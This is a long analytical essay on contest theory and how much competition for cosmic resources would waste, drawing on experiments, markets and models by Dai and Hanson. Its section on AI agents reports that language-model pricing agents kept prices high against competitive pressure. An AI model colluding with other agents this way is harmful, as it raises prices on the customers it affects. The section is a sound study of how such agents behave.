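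A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with r = 1, shows the basic idea. If each side has won once, the third battle is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each side spends 25 and expects to gain 25. In the second battle, the side that won the first has 75 at stake, because it will get 100 if it wins again and expects 25 if it loses. Its opponent has only 25 at stake, because a win would merely bring it level. The leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7, and the leader wins three times in four. In the first battle, each side spends 16.4. Allowing for the one-in-four chance of a third battle, total spending averages 64, which is more than the 50 spent in a single battle but well below 100 because falling behind discourages the laggard.

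Deng and colleagues prove that in every contest that some finite run of battles can end, the dissipation rate stays below one. With r = 1, it must be less than

1 − (1/4)ᴸ

where L is the smallest number of battles that could finish the contest. The quarter comes from a single even battle, in which each side keeps a quarter of what is at stake. The proof follows the shortest path to victory. At the end of that path the two sides jointly have the whole prize. One battle earlier, their joint prospects must be worth more than a quarter of that, two battles earlier more than a sixteenth, and so on back to the start, where something is always left.

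On its own this guarantee is weak. If a contest needs at least ten battles, it ensures only that about a millionth of the prize is left unspent. In many contests, though, discouragement leaves far more unspent. In a *tug-of-war*, a side wins when it is a given number of battles ahead. With r = 1, Deng and colleagues' equations give a dissipation rate of about 63 percent, whether the winner needs a lead of two battles or two thousand. In a long tug-of-war, a side one battle ahead wins the next about 81 percent of the time. A side two ahead wins it 98 percent of the time, because its opponent has almost given up, even if the finish is still thousands of battles away.

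Deng and colleagues trace this to what they call *exchangeability*, meaning that only the number of wins matters and not their order, so an early win never loses its importance. Order does matter when a side must win K battles in a row, because one defeat wipes out its whole lead. The side that is behind therefore always has reason to fight on, and as K grows the rivals use up almost the entire prize.

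The general condition for losing almost the whole value of the prize is *transient dominance*. Roughly, this means that each side is almost certain, at some point before the end, to reach a position where it expects to gain almost nothing. Suppose each side has at least a 99 percent chance of reaching a position where it expects to gain at most 1 percent of the prize. At the start, each side can then expect at most 2 percent, 1 percent from reaching such a position and 1 percent from the chance that it never does. Together they can expect at most 4 percent, so at least 96 percent goes on effort. Deng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any contest in which rivals spend nearly the whole value of the prize has transient dominance.

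The main example is the *iterated incumbency contest*. A coin toss decides the first incumbent. In each of many rounds, a shock such as a new technology may reopen the competition, and the incumbent after the last round gets the prize. A reopened round favours the incumbent, which needs to win only one battle to stay in place, while the challenger has to win several in a row. If the challenger needs two wins and r = 1, the incumbent survives seven reopened rounds in eight. Over enough rounds, however, it will almost certainly lose its place, and both sides know this. The incumbent spends heavily to avoid becoming the challenger, and the challenger keeps trying because another shock may come. In the long run, they waste 91 percent of the prize if the challenger needs two wins in a row, and 99.8 percent if it needs three.

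Deng and colleagues compare this contest to Nokia's and Kodak's loss of their markets to new technologies, and to finches on a Galápagos island, where a drought suddenly gave large beaks the advantage over small ones. These are illustrations, and nobody has fitted the model to either case. The examples still suggest when a long rivalry in space would be most wasteful. If each side's gains add up, the contest resembles a tug-of-war, and one side gives up early. If discoveries keep erasing the leader's advantage, the contest stays open and the spending continues. Actors whose technology was already close to the physical limits would presumably make few such discoveries.

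Two features of the model limit how far it applies. Luck affects who wins each battle, so the model doesn't contradict the all-pay auction, where rivals can spend the whole value of the prize in a single round without luck. The model also awards the prize only at the end, whereas a side that captures a star system in one battle may be able to keep it whatever happens later. In earlier work that Deng and colleagues cite, such intermediate prizes reduce discouragement and keep rivals spending.

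### The argument for full dissipation

The argument that competition for cosmic resources would consume their whole value needs six premises:

1. Effort decides who wins.
2. The rivals are evenly matched, or newcomers as capable as the best of them can join freely.
3. Each rival can spend up to the full value of the prize, and each extra unit of effort costs as much as the one before.
4. The effort produces nothing useful.
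5. Winning settles the matter, so the winner keeps the prize at no further cost.
6. The rivals cannot make an agreement that spares them the contest.

If all six hold, the competition destroys on average as much as the prize is worth.

The theorem needs the first three premises. How decisive effort must be (premise 1) depends on which half of premise 2 is true. Two evenly matched rivals spend the prize's full value only if effort is highly decisive, with r of 2 or more. With free entry, much less decisive effort is enough, provided that entry costs are small and count as part of the spending. Premise 3 rules out steeply rising costs, which would protect part of the prize, and any limit on what a rival can spend. The theorem also assumes that rivals care only about their average winnings and that each knows how much the prize is worth to the others.

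The other three premises are needed to apply the theorem to the real world. Premise 4 affects only how much of the rivals' spending is waste, not how much they spend.

Premise 6 is already part of the mathematical game, because the players can choose only how much to spend. Actual rivals might also be able to divide the stars or toss a coin for them. The theorem would then describe what they could expect if negotiations failed.

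Without premise 5, the loss may just come later. If a system is worth 100 but its owner must spend 40 guarding it, winning is worth only 60, and evenly matched rivals in an all-pay auction will together spend 60 to get it. The winner then spends 40 on defence, so the whole 100 is still lost.

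## How much rivals spend in experiments and real markets

The theorems about dissipation assume that rivals calculate well and care only about their own average winnings. When economists pay people to play the same games, most groups spend more than the equilibrium amount, and some spend more than the prize is worth.

In a typical experiment, each player receives some money and chooses how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. The experimenter sets the value of the prize and the role of luck, which makes actual spending easy to compare with the equilibrium. Millner and Pratt ran the first such test of a Tullock contest in 1989. Two players competed for $8 with r = 1, so in equilibrium each spends $2. The players spent significantly more than that on average, and the amounts varied widely between players, although in theory equal rivals spend the same.

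Later experiments mostly agree. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 of them, all with equal rivals and r = 1, and 28 found significant overspending. In the median experiment, rivals spent 72 percent more than the equilibrium amount. That would raise the dissipation rate from 50 to 86 percent for two players, and from 75 to 129 percent for four. With more rivals, it takes less overspending to use up the whole prize, because equilibrium spending is already closer to the prize's value. Two rivals would have to spend twice the equilibrium amount, but ten would have to spend only 11 percent more than it.

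Larger groups also overspend by more. Sheremeta reports an experiment in which Lim and colleagues varied the number of players, and their results imply these dissipation rates:

| Number of players | Equilibrium | Overspending | Actual dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

When nine people together spend almost three times the value of a prize, they lose money on average. They can afford this in a laboratory because the experimenter usually gives them the money they spend. In a long rivalry outside the laboratory, some would presumably go bankrupt or quit, so this figure is a poor guide to how much a lasting contest would waste.

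People also overspend in all-pay auctions, at least in those with more than two bidders. Pairs often stay close to the equilibrium. In *All-Pay Auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had larger groups bid repeatedly for the same prize and found drastic overbidding. Bigger groups spent more in total at first, but after a few rounds group size no longer affected total spending, as the theory predicts.

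Players don't always overspend, though. In experiments where each player's performance is their effort plus luck, average effort is close to the prediction. These contests usually have rising costs, and a player who makes no effort can still win. Either feature might restrain people.

### Why people overspend

One explanation is error. A player who didn't understand the game might choose at random any amount from zero to all their money, so players with more money would spend more on average. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four who competed for a prize of 120. In equilibrium, each player spends 22.5, whether they start with 60 or 40. Players who started with 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players who started with 40 spent 21.0. Random choice would have given 30 and 20. In total, the groups that started with 60 each spent 98 percent of the prize's value, and the groups that started with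 40 each spent 70 percent.

Players given more money may also spend more simply because they are richer. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) report in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* that earlier analyses of the same 30 experiments found that overspending first rises with players' starting money and then falls, a pattern that simple random error would not produce.

Errors persist partly because the players who make them lose little. Suppose four players compete for a prize worth 100. In equilibrium, each spends 18.75 and expects to gain 6.25. If one of them spends 37.5 instead, that player still expects to gain 2.5. The mistake reduces the player's expected gain by less than 4 but adds almost 19 to the total waste. Noisy feedback makes the mistake harder to notice, since a player who spends too much often wins anyway. When Chowdhury and colleagues divided the prize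 in proportion to effort instead of giving it all to one winner, players came closer to the equilibrium. That is encouraging for contests over regions with many star systems, where luck averages out and each side gets a roughly proportional share.

Some people also seem to like winning for its own sake. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta asked players to compete for a prize of zero and told them they would still have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 percent bid something, and they tended to be the players who had bid more for the real prizes. Some may have bid because they felt the experimenter expected it, and others because they were confused.

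If each player values winning at an extra amount w on top of the prize V, equilibrium spending rises in proportion to V + w. A joy of winning worth 72 percent of the prize would explain the median result without any mistakes by the players. But if w is a fixed amount, about the same for a galaxy as for a few dollars, it would have no noticeable effect on a contest for galaxies. It would matter there only if it grew with the prize, and Sheremeta treats whether it does as an open question.

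Rivalry is more worrying, because its effect does not shrink as prizes grow. Mago and colleagues fitted a model in which players care about the gap between their own winnings and the group's average. They estimated that 67 percent of their players wanted to come out ahead of the others, and 51 percent got some pleasure from winning itself. In this model, players who care only about the gap together spend the whole value of the prize, even when there are two of them and r = 1. With a prize of 100, each spends 50, instead of the 25 they would spend if they cared only about their own winnings. They spend more because each unit costs a player one unit but also lowers the average by half a unit, so the player loses only half a unit relative to the average.

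Rivals who want to beat each other will spend twice as much as rivals who want only the prize, even if they calculate their best strategy perfectly.

Other tendencies push spending down. People spend less if they dislike risk or losses, or if they had to earn their starting money instead of receiving it as a gift. Communication has the largest effect. Cason and colleagues found that two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments that Sheremeta describes, players often settled the contest with a payment or a coin toss, even when the result was not binding. So the sixth premise of the argument for full dissipation, that the rivals cannot make an agreement, often fails when students compete for a few dollars.

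### Licences, coins and trades

Laboratory players are mostly beginners. Markets show what experienced rivals do with large sums, but outsiders can rarely see all the effort and sometimes can't see the prize.

In the 1980s, the United States regulator gave away most cellular telephone licences by lottery. Entry was cheap, and almost anyone could apply. The regulator received nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who had bought a ready-made form and had no plan to run a telephone network. One group of winners sold the licence for Cape Cod to a telephone company for $41 million. If we assume that each application cost $1,000, applicants spent nearly $400 million in total, about the price of ten such licences.

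The regulator gave away hundreds of licences, so applicants probably spent much less than the licences turned out to be worth. This doesn't refute the free-entry argument, because people had to decide whether to apply before anyone knew how popular mobile phones would be, and they may have spent about what the licences seemed worth at the time. Some of the money was profit for the firms that sold the forms, which is a transfer rather than waste.

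Bitcoin mining comes closer to the textbook model. Miners' computers race to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes one miner wins newly created coins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power, so r = 1, and anyone can join by buying machines. The theory predicts that when there are many small miners, they will together spend almost as much on mining as the reward is worth.

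A rough calculation for 2024 is consistent with that. After April, miners received about 450 new coins a day, worth about $10 billion a year at $60,000 each. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the network used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost about $7 billion, or 70 percent of the reward, not counting machines, buildings and staff.

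The calculation is sensitive to the price of the coin, which can double faster than miners can install machines. Miners with unusually cheap power also keep some profit, as a strong contestant does against many weak ones. The spending isn't pure waste, because it makes the record of payments hard to falsify. Even so, miners knowingly use up most of a multi-billion-dollar prize every year in competing for it.

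Very small leads decide contests between high-speed traders. When a share price moves in one market, the first firm to react can trade at the old price in another, and the second firm gets nothing. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied such races on the London Stock Exchange and found about one a minute for each large company's shares. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won more than 80 percent of the races.

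The prize for being fastest in the world's stock markets is estimated at about $5 billion a year. Nobody has published a good figure for what firms spend on speed, but individual projects suggest it is a lot. One company spent around $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cut about three thousandths of a second from a round trip, but microwave links were soon faster. This resembles the contests in which new discoveries keep erasing the leader's advantage.

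In US politics, by contrast, donations are small compared with the government spending they might influence. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) report in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that defence firms and people connected with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in the 2000 elections, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. If the contracts were a prize that donations could win, the dissipation rate would be about 0.01%.

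They argue that donations mostly aren't bids for favours. Individuals give most of the money, usually in small sums, as a way of taking part in politics, and most studies of votes in Congress find that donations have no clear effect. In terms of the model, an extra dollar buys almost no extra chance of winning, so hardly anyone spends more.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap. Most of the $134 billion pays for making weapons, so the prize is only the profit. If profit were a tenth of the total, donations would be about a thousandth of the prize. Firms also compete by hiring lobbyists, placing factories in politically important districts and having engineers write proposals, none of which counts as a donation. Small donations therefore show that donating is cheap or useless, but not how much the firms spend in total.

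### What AI agents spend

Few experiments have put AI systems in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for published comparisons of language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. The closest substitutes are a live auction in which people faced trained AI agents and a few experiments in which language models played each other.

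Ferraz and Houf (2026) ran the live auction in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*. Their 1,395 participants each played 30 rounds against a person or an AI agent for a prize of 100 points. A player could raise the bid at any time, and whoever was behind could give up. Both then paid their own final bids. In the median pair, the winning bid averaged 50 points. The loser paid too, which implies that the two together spent between 50 and 95 percent of the prize. In 14 percent of pairs, the average winning bid alone exceeded the prize. However, participants could not finish with less than zero, so those already deep in debt had nothing more to lose by bidding.

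One AI agent learned to imitate human players, and the other learned to favour the choices that had worked out best for them. Facing either agent lowered the median price by about 9 points. But both sides finished with a gain in only 5 percent of these pairs, compared with 15 percent of human pairs. Two people sometimes learned to take turns winning at a low price, but the agents had seen this too rarely to learn it. The second agent earned more on average than the first but lost 85 points in its median match. Telling participants that their opponent might be a machine trained to play optimally also lowered the price by 9 points, whatever the opponent really was.

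Language models can play the equilibrium under some instructions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, with each share equal to the agent's fraction of the total bids. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1. The resource was worth 2 to each of two agents, so the equilibrium bid was 0.5. Agents told to think only about the current round settled on that bid, so together they used up half the prize.

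In another version, the instructions covered ten rounds and pointed out that both agents would gain if both bid less. One agent soon cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, which reduced total spending to 15 percent of the prize, and eventually to almost nothing. That is far below what people spend, but the instructions had more or less given the agents the strategy, including when to punish a rival that bid high. Cooperation also failed in groups where agents could see only the total of all bids, and in a similar game about production when one agent had much more to gain than the other.

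Newer language models also make fewer mistakes in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with published results for people. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when bidders knew what the item was worth to them. The other models were less accurate and often erred in the opposite direction from people.

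If AI-empowered actors calculate that well, they should avoid overspending that comes from error. In a two-sided Tullock contest with r = 1, removing all of the median overspending would cut the dissipation rate from 86 to 50 percent, the share of the prize that perfect calculators would still spend. In an all-pay auction between equals, perfect calculators would together still spend the whole value of the prize on average. Perfect calculation also would not remove a wish to beat the other side, which an AI system might acquire from its training or from the people it works for.

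Rivals need some way to hold back together if they are to spend less than the equilibrium amount, and language models sometimes find one. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that pricing agents can keep prices high even when the cheapest seller takes the whole market. In such a market, each seller is tempted to undercut the others slightly until no profit is left, much as rivals in an all-pay auction are tempted to outbid each other slightly. The stability of the high prices depended on which kinds of agents competed with each other.

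Some language models hold back far more than others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. The models played competitive games in similar ways, but in cooperation games GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 percent of the time. Cooperation rates also rose or fell sharply between generations of the same company's models, so these results are weak evidence of how later models will behave.

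Affonso's results for the last round of ten are the most relevant to a contest for galaxies, which can end permanently once someone has claimed everything within reach. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round.

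## Paying for the fight out of what one already owns

The argument for full dissipation assumes that each rival can spend as much as the prize is worth. A firm that wants a television licence can often borrow the money. But two actors who own one galaxy between them can't burn a hundred galaxies' worth of fuel to win a hundred more. They can spend only what they already have, which may be very little compared with a prize as large as the reachable universe.

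### Two players and two galaxies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a small model of this problem in 2026, during an online discussion of whether competition would waste most of the universe. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy. They compete for a second galaxy of the same size by using up parts of the first. If they use up amounts c_A and c_B, player A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

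The first part is what A keeps of the old galaxy, and the second is its share of the new one. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 1, so the usual stopping condition for A is

c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1

Since the players are alike, they spend the same amount c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, so c = 0.25.

Each player therefore burns half of what it had. Together they burn half a galaxy, which is half of their starting stock, half of the prize's value, and a quarter of their stock and the prize combined. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had split the new galaxy peacefully. Others in the discussion doubted that extra spending would gain a player much, because probes may reach nearly their top speed using very few resources.

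Dai worked out only this case. The extensions below are illustrations using the same algebra. If n players each own an equal part of the first galaxy, together they burn (n − 1)/n of it, the usual dissipation rate for r = 1. As the number of players grows, the loss approaches the whole first galaxy, which is half of all the resources.

### When the prize is larger than the players' holdings

In Dai's example, the players have enough resources to spend as much as they want. If instead the prize were 100 galaxies and each player owned only half a galaxy, each would want to spend 25 galaxies and would therefore spend everything it had. A player that held back half of its stock would save a quarter of a galaxy, but its share of the prize would fall from a half to a third, so it would lose almost 17 galaxies. Together, the players would use up one galaxy out of 101.

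This table shows what happens with two players who together own one galaxy.

| Size of the prize, in galaxies | Total effort | Dissipation rate | Share of everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The share of all resources lost is greatest when the prize is twice as large as the players' combined holdings, which is just large enough to make them spend everything they own. They can't spend more for a larger prize, so the share lost falls as the prize grows. Two actors who owned only the solar system and competed for the 4 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's count could spend the whole Sun on the contest and lose less than a billionth of a billionth of all resources, at least in the first round.

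Unequal wealth lowers spending further when the higher bidder always wins. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to both rivals, but one owns 70 and the other 30. The poorer rival can't bid above 30, so the richer one can win by bidding slightly more. In equilibrium the poorer rival stays out 70 percent of the time, and the two together spend 30 on average. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each would spend 25, which both can afford, so the less decisive contest wastes more, 50 in total. Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, show that limited budgets can reverse the usual ranking in this way. They also find that rivals with limited budgets tend to spend less in total than the prize is worth, even when newcomers can join.

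Borrowing lets a single rival spend more than it owns. It can also add costs of its own, and Che and Gale warn that the rivals' spending may then understate the waste. But a loan of fuel has to come out of somebody's existing stock, so if the starting total includes the lenders' resources, the rivals and lenders together still can't burn more than they own.

### The most that one round can destroy

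Let W be everything the rivals own at the start, and assume that nobody can take it from them. Let V be the unclaimed prize. For any contest success function, the average loss in one round can't exceed the smaller of W and V.

Until someone wins the prize, rivals can spend only what they already own, so W is a physical limit on their spending. The prize's value, V, is a limit in any equilibrium where rivals are free to stay out and keep what they have.

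Rivals can't burn more than they own, and on average they have no reason to burn more than the prize is worth. One round therefore destroys, on average, at most half of their combined wealth and the prize, and it can destroy exactly half. Suppose two rivals own 50 each and a prize of 100 goes to the higher bidder, with ties settled by a coin flip and both bids lost. Both bid all they have, which burns 100 of the total 200. On average each ends up with 50, the same as if neither had competed and the prize had gone unclaimed.

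The limit of V holds only if rivals calculate well, and laboratory players often don't. The groups of nine mentioned earlier spent 293 percent of a prize. If the members of such a group had together started with three times the prize's value, they would have stayed within the limit of W but lost 73 percent of their starting wealth and the prize combined.

### When each prize pays for the next contest

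A winner can spend its new resources on a further contest, so the limit for one round doesn't determine what happens over many. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) gives an example of how much early gains can matter. One group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away, which it reaches in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to go straight there, but it can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby systems. Sandberg adds that the stronger group has made a mistake, because it could have taken the nearby systems itself. Two sensible rivals would fight over the near systems first and use the resources gained there to fight over the far ones.

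More distant prizes are much bigger. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, so doubling the distance gives eight times as much. Suppose rivals start with 1 unit and compete for prizes of 8, 64 and then 512, spending everything they have each time. They use up 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of the 585 units, and they keep the last prize because there is nothing left to compete for. About seven eighths of the total survives, and adding more rounds hardly changes that fraction.

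Spending everything in each round but keeping the last prize is close to what the two-player model predicts. Players spend all they have once the prize is large enough relative to their holdings, and a prize eight times as large as those holdings is well past that point. Winnings that will help in later rounds are worth more than their own size, which gives the players even more reason to spend, but they have nothing more to spend.

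How much survives depends on how fast the prizes grow. If each is twice the last, half of everything survives. If they are all the same size, the loss can be almost total. For example, suppose two evenly matched bidders together start with holdings worth one prize and compete for a hundred equal prizes, each going to the higher bidder. If they treat each round on its own, they together spend one prize's worth per round on average and end up with what they started with, which is 1/101 of the total. The hundred rounds destroy 99 percent, even though no single round destroys more than half of what is then at stake. If each round were instead a Tullock contest with r = 1, they would keep about half of the total.

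So the share of matter wasted depends heavily on the length of the hops. If probes advance by a fixed distance instead of doubling it, each new shell of galaxies is only slightly larger than the last. In a region whose radius is 100 hops, the outermost shell holds about 3 percent of the matter. Rivals who used up each shell to win the next would consume the other 97 percent.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models something close to this. Colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow, and launch seeds at further oases. At the leading edge, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to settle a new one, so each generation uses its resources to produce a successor of about its own size. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes explicit the premise that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. If Armstrong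 and Sandberg are right that direct launches need only two or three generations of probes, there are too few generations for the losses to build up this way.

### How the loss could be larger

All these limits assume that the rivals can't lose what they already own. If the loser must also give up territory, the limit of V no longer holds, but average spending still can't exceed W if the rivals spend only what they held at the start.

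The limit of W also disappears if rivals can fight with resources from the prize itself. Two actors might each land a single probe in a new galaxy, build up an industry from local material, and fight over the rest. Their old holdings would then hardly limit them. If each had taken a quarter of the galaxy before the fighting started, the remaining half would be a prize equal to their combined local holdings, as in Dai's model. With r = 1, they would use up a quarter of the galaxy in the fight. A more decisive contest could use up half of it. Galaxies where several rivals arrive at about the same time are therefore more worrying than galaxies that rivals try to reach from afar, because rivals already there can use local resources to fight.

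Fighting can also damage the prize, and the attacker may need few resources to do it. One unit of weapons might wreck a thousand units of somebody's industry, or scatter material too widely to be worth collecting again. Hanson thinks long-distance weapons might let an attacker destroy a settled oasis with few resources, even where conquering it would take more than it gained. The calculations above don't limit that kind of loss, because they include only what rivals choose to use up.

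### How fast an actor can spend a star

Dai's players can spend any part of their galaxy immediately, but most of the usable energy in a real galaxy is in stars, which release it slowly. Over a lifetime of about 10 billion years, the Sun gives off less than a thousandth of the energy contained in its mass. An actor that relied on sunlight for energy and had a thousand years to prepare for a contest could spend only one ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime output, though that would still be enough to repeat Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch about 1.5 million times.

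To use up a star faster, an actor would have to take it apart. *Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) estimates the energy needed to lift material off the Sun to keep it from brightening as it ages. Removing 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would take roughly 0.03 percent of the Sun's output. At the same energy per kilogram, the Sun's entire output could dismantle it in about 30 million years. With a cruder method that the paper also considers, dismantling it would take about 3 billion years.

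Thirty million years is short compared with the life of a star, but a delay that long could lose a race to other galaxies. Suppose one actor launches a probe immediately at 99 percent of the speed of light, while another first spends 30 million years freeing up more fuel. Ignoring the expansion of space, the second actor would arrive after the first at any galaxy within about 3 billion light-years, even if its probes travelled at the speed of light.

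Neither figure is a firm lower limit, however. Fusing the hydrogen lifted from the Sun would release about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting it took, so the process could speed itself up if someone could build enough reactors and get rid of the heat. Dai raises the possibility of using small black holes to turn matter into radiation, which would release far more energy than fusion. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilization can convert mass into energy freely. If that is right, almost all of a star's mass could serve as fuel. Nobody knows how to build a device that does this, and much of the disagreement about waste is about whether anyone ever will.

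A limit on how fast players can use their resources works like a smaller starting stock. If Dai's two players could use only a thousandth of their galaxy before the contest ended, they would burn that thousandth, and the loss would drop from a quarter of everything to 0.05% of it.

This also makes the outcome in Hanson's work less wasteful than the title of the 1998 paper suggests. The leading colonists use up only what helps them grow and launch quickly. Hanson compares what they leave behind to the aftermath of a wildfire that has burned the kindling but left the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched, and the 1998 paper predicts large regions with vast unused resources. Neither work estimates what fraction of the total is used up. The fraction would be tiny if the colonists used a few thousand years of starlight, but close to one if they used most of the mass of the stars.

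### What saved resources are worth

Dai's formula counts a unit kept at home as equal to a unit won abroad, but rivals might value them differently. If each values a kept unit at λ times a won one, the same algebra shows that each player spends c = 1/(4λ). Players who value a kept unit twice as much as a won one each spend an eighth of a galaxy instead of a quarter, while those who value it half as much spend everything they own.

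An actor gives up little by using resources it would otherwise lose. A star shines whether or not anyone collects the light, so an actor that has no other use for this century's sunlight might as well use it for probes. Saving the star's fuel for later takes deliberate work. In Scoggins and Kipping's model, lifting material off the Sun from now on would extend the main, hydrogen-burning part of its life from about 10 billion years to 16 or 20 billion.

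An actor with *locust values*, which favour expansion for its own sake, would place no value on saved resources. Models of war often include the same assumption. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (2018) mentions kinds of contest with limited budgets, including Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. In the classic version of these games, unused troops are worth nothing, so each side commits them all.

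A player can suffer even if only its opponent has locust values. If a locust actor in Dai's model spends its whole half-galaxy, an ordinary player does best by spending about 0.21 of a galaxy. The ordinary player then gets 29 percent of the new galaxy and finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against an opponent like itself. Together the two players use up 35 percent of all the resources, including the new galaxy. Spending more to match the locust would leave the ordinary player even worse off.

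A "locust" actor, which burns everything it has in each round, has nothing left once the frontier has moved on. Hanson argues that colonists could stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of their resources to settling places the race had left behind, and that these settlers would determine what happened there. If he is right, the race selects only weakly against actors that want to save.

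Impatience, by contrast, reduces what an actor will spend on distant galaxies. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody can collect anything there for at least 2.5 million years. An actor that discounts the future by one part in a million per year would value Andromeda at about 8 percent of an equal galaxy available now, and would spend about 8 percent as much on trying to win it. At the discount rates people use for ordinary investments, it would spend nothing. Only very patient rivals would fight hard over distant galaxies, and patient rivals have more reason to care about what they burn. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of resources lies in the far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. This need not change how much patient rivals spend, because the factor applies both to the fuel they burn and to the galaxies they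 hope to win, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Actors who already have plenty might lose interest in gaining more. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) studies rivals who benefit less from each extra unit they win. If the benefit is the square root of the amount won, two rivals with r = 1 together spend 25 percent of a prize of 2, but only 2.5 percent of a prize of 200. The percentage falls towards zero as the prize grows. It can exceed 100 for very small prizes, because the first small amounts won are worth so much to each side.

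In that model, though, each additional unit of effort costs the same, while each additional unit of winnings is worth less. A rival that uses galaxies to compete for galaxies can add what it wins to what it saves. If chance plays no part in how the prize is shared, each side will choose the effort that leaves it with the most galaxies in total. Diminishing returns don't change that choice, because more galaxies are still better than fewer. Dickson and colleagues' result applies if the two kinds of resources serve different purposes, for example if an actor needs its home galaxy for its population and wants distant ones only as a reserve.

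When the winner takes everything, diminishing returns make an actor more reluctant to spend its last resources. In the contest for 100 galaxies, a player that held back one percent of its half-galaxy would lower its chance of winning from 50 percent to 49.75 percent. In a galaxy like the Milky Way, that one percent would contain about 500 million stars. An actor would surely keep those stars if it cared mainly about having enough, but would spend them on the contest if it wanted only the largest possible total.

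## Racing to arrive first

An actor may decide that its stars are worth more unburned. In Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, such decisions hardly affect the frontier, because settlers who conserve their resources fall behind.

The model assumes that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever lands there first, because claims would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. It also assumes that settlers want different things, each colony acts on its own, and the expansion continues for many generations. Settlers who stop to enjoy or save what they have reach the next star late and find it occupied. Eventually the front consists of descendants of the fastest settlers, regardless of what most of the first settlers wanted.

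### Growth at the stops, losses in between

Each colony in the model begins as a single *seed*, Hanson's word for a probe. It grows for a time s and then launches N seeds at speed v towards stars a distance x away. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them, so on average a colony must launch A seeds for one to arrive. Each colony therefore has N/A successors on average. If we ignore the time a seed needs to stop, one cycle takes T = s + x/v, and the line of settlers advances at an average speed of x/T. Hanson looks for the strategy that maximizes x/T while keeping N/A at least 1.

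Suppose a colony needs 100 years to build 1,000 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light (0.5c), and one in ten seeds survives each 10 light-years of travel.

| Length of each hop | Successors per colony | Time per cycle | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light-years | 10 | 140 years | 0.14c |
| 30 light-years | 1 | 160 years | 0.19c |
| 40 light-years | 0.1 | 180 years | 0.22c |

Of settlers who hop 20, 30 or 40 light-years at a time, only those who hop 30 can stay at the front. Settlers who hop 20 multiply tenfold every cycle but fall steadily behind. Hops of 40 would be faster still, but colonies would then leave an average of only 0.1 successors each, so the line would die out.

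The same reasoning explains why growth at each stop matches the losses in flight. If colonies at the front left more than one successor on average, some could get ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther. They would lose more seeds but still leave enough successors to survive. This remains possible until colonies leave exactly one successor on average. In the example, a colony turns everything it can build in a century into 1,000 seeds and loses 999 of them.

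The losses would continue even with better seeds. Hanson calculates that when the danger per light-year is constant, a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Colonies would therefore devote enormous resources to tougher seeds and launch fewer of them, but each colony's output would still go into producing one successor.

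Settlers who fall behind may waste even more. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson expects them to gamble, since a moderate speed would leave them behind and only a lucky long shot could return them to the front. The best stars ahead of them already have owners, so they also spend more on scouting, manoeuvring and fighting.

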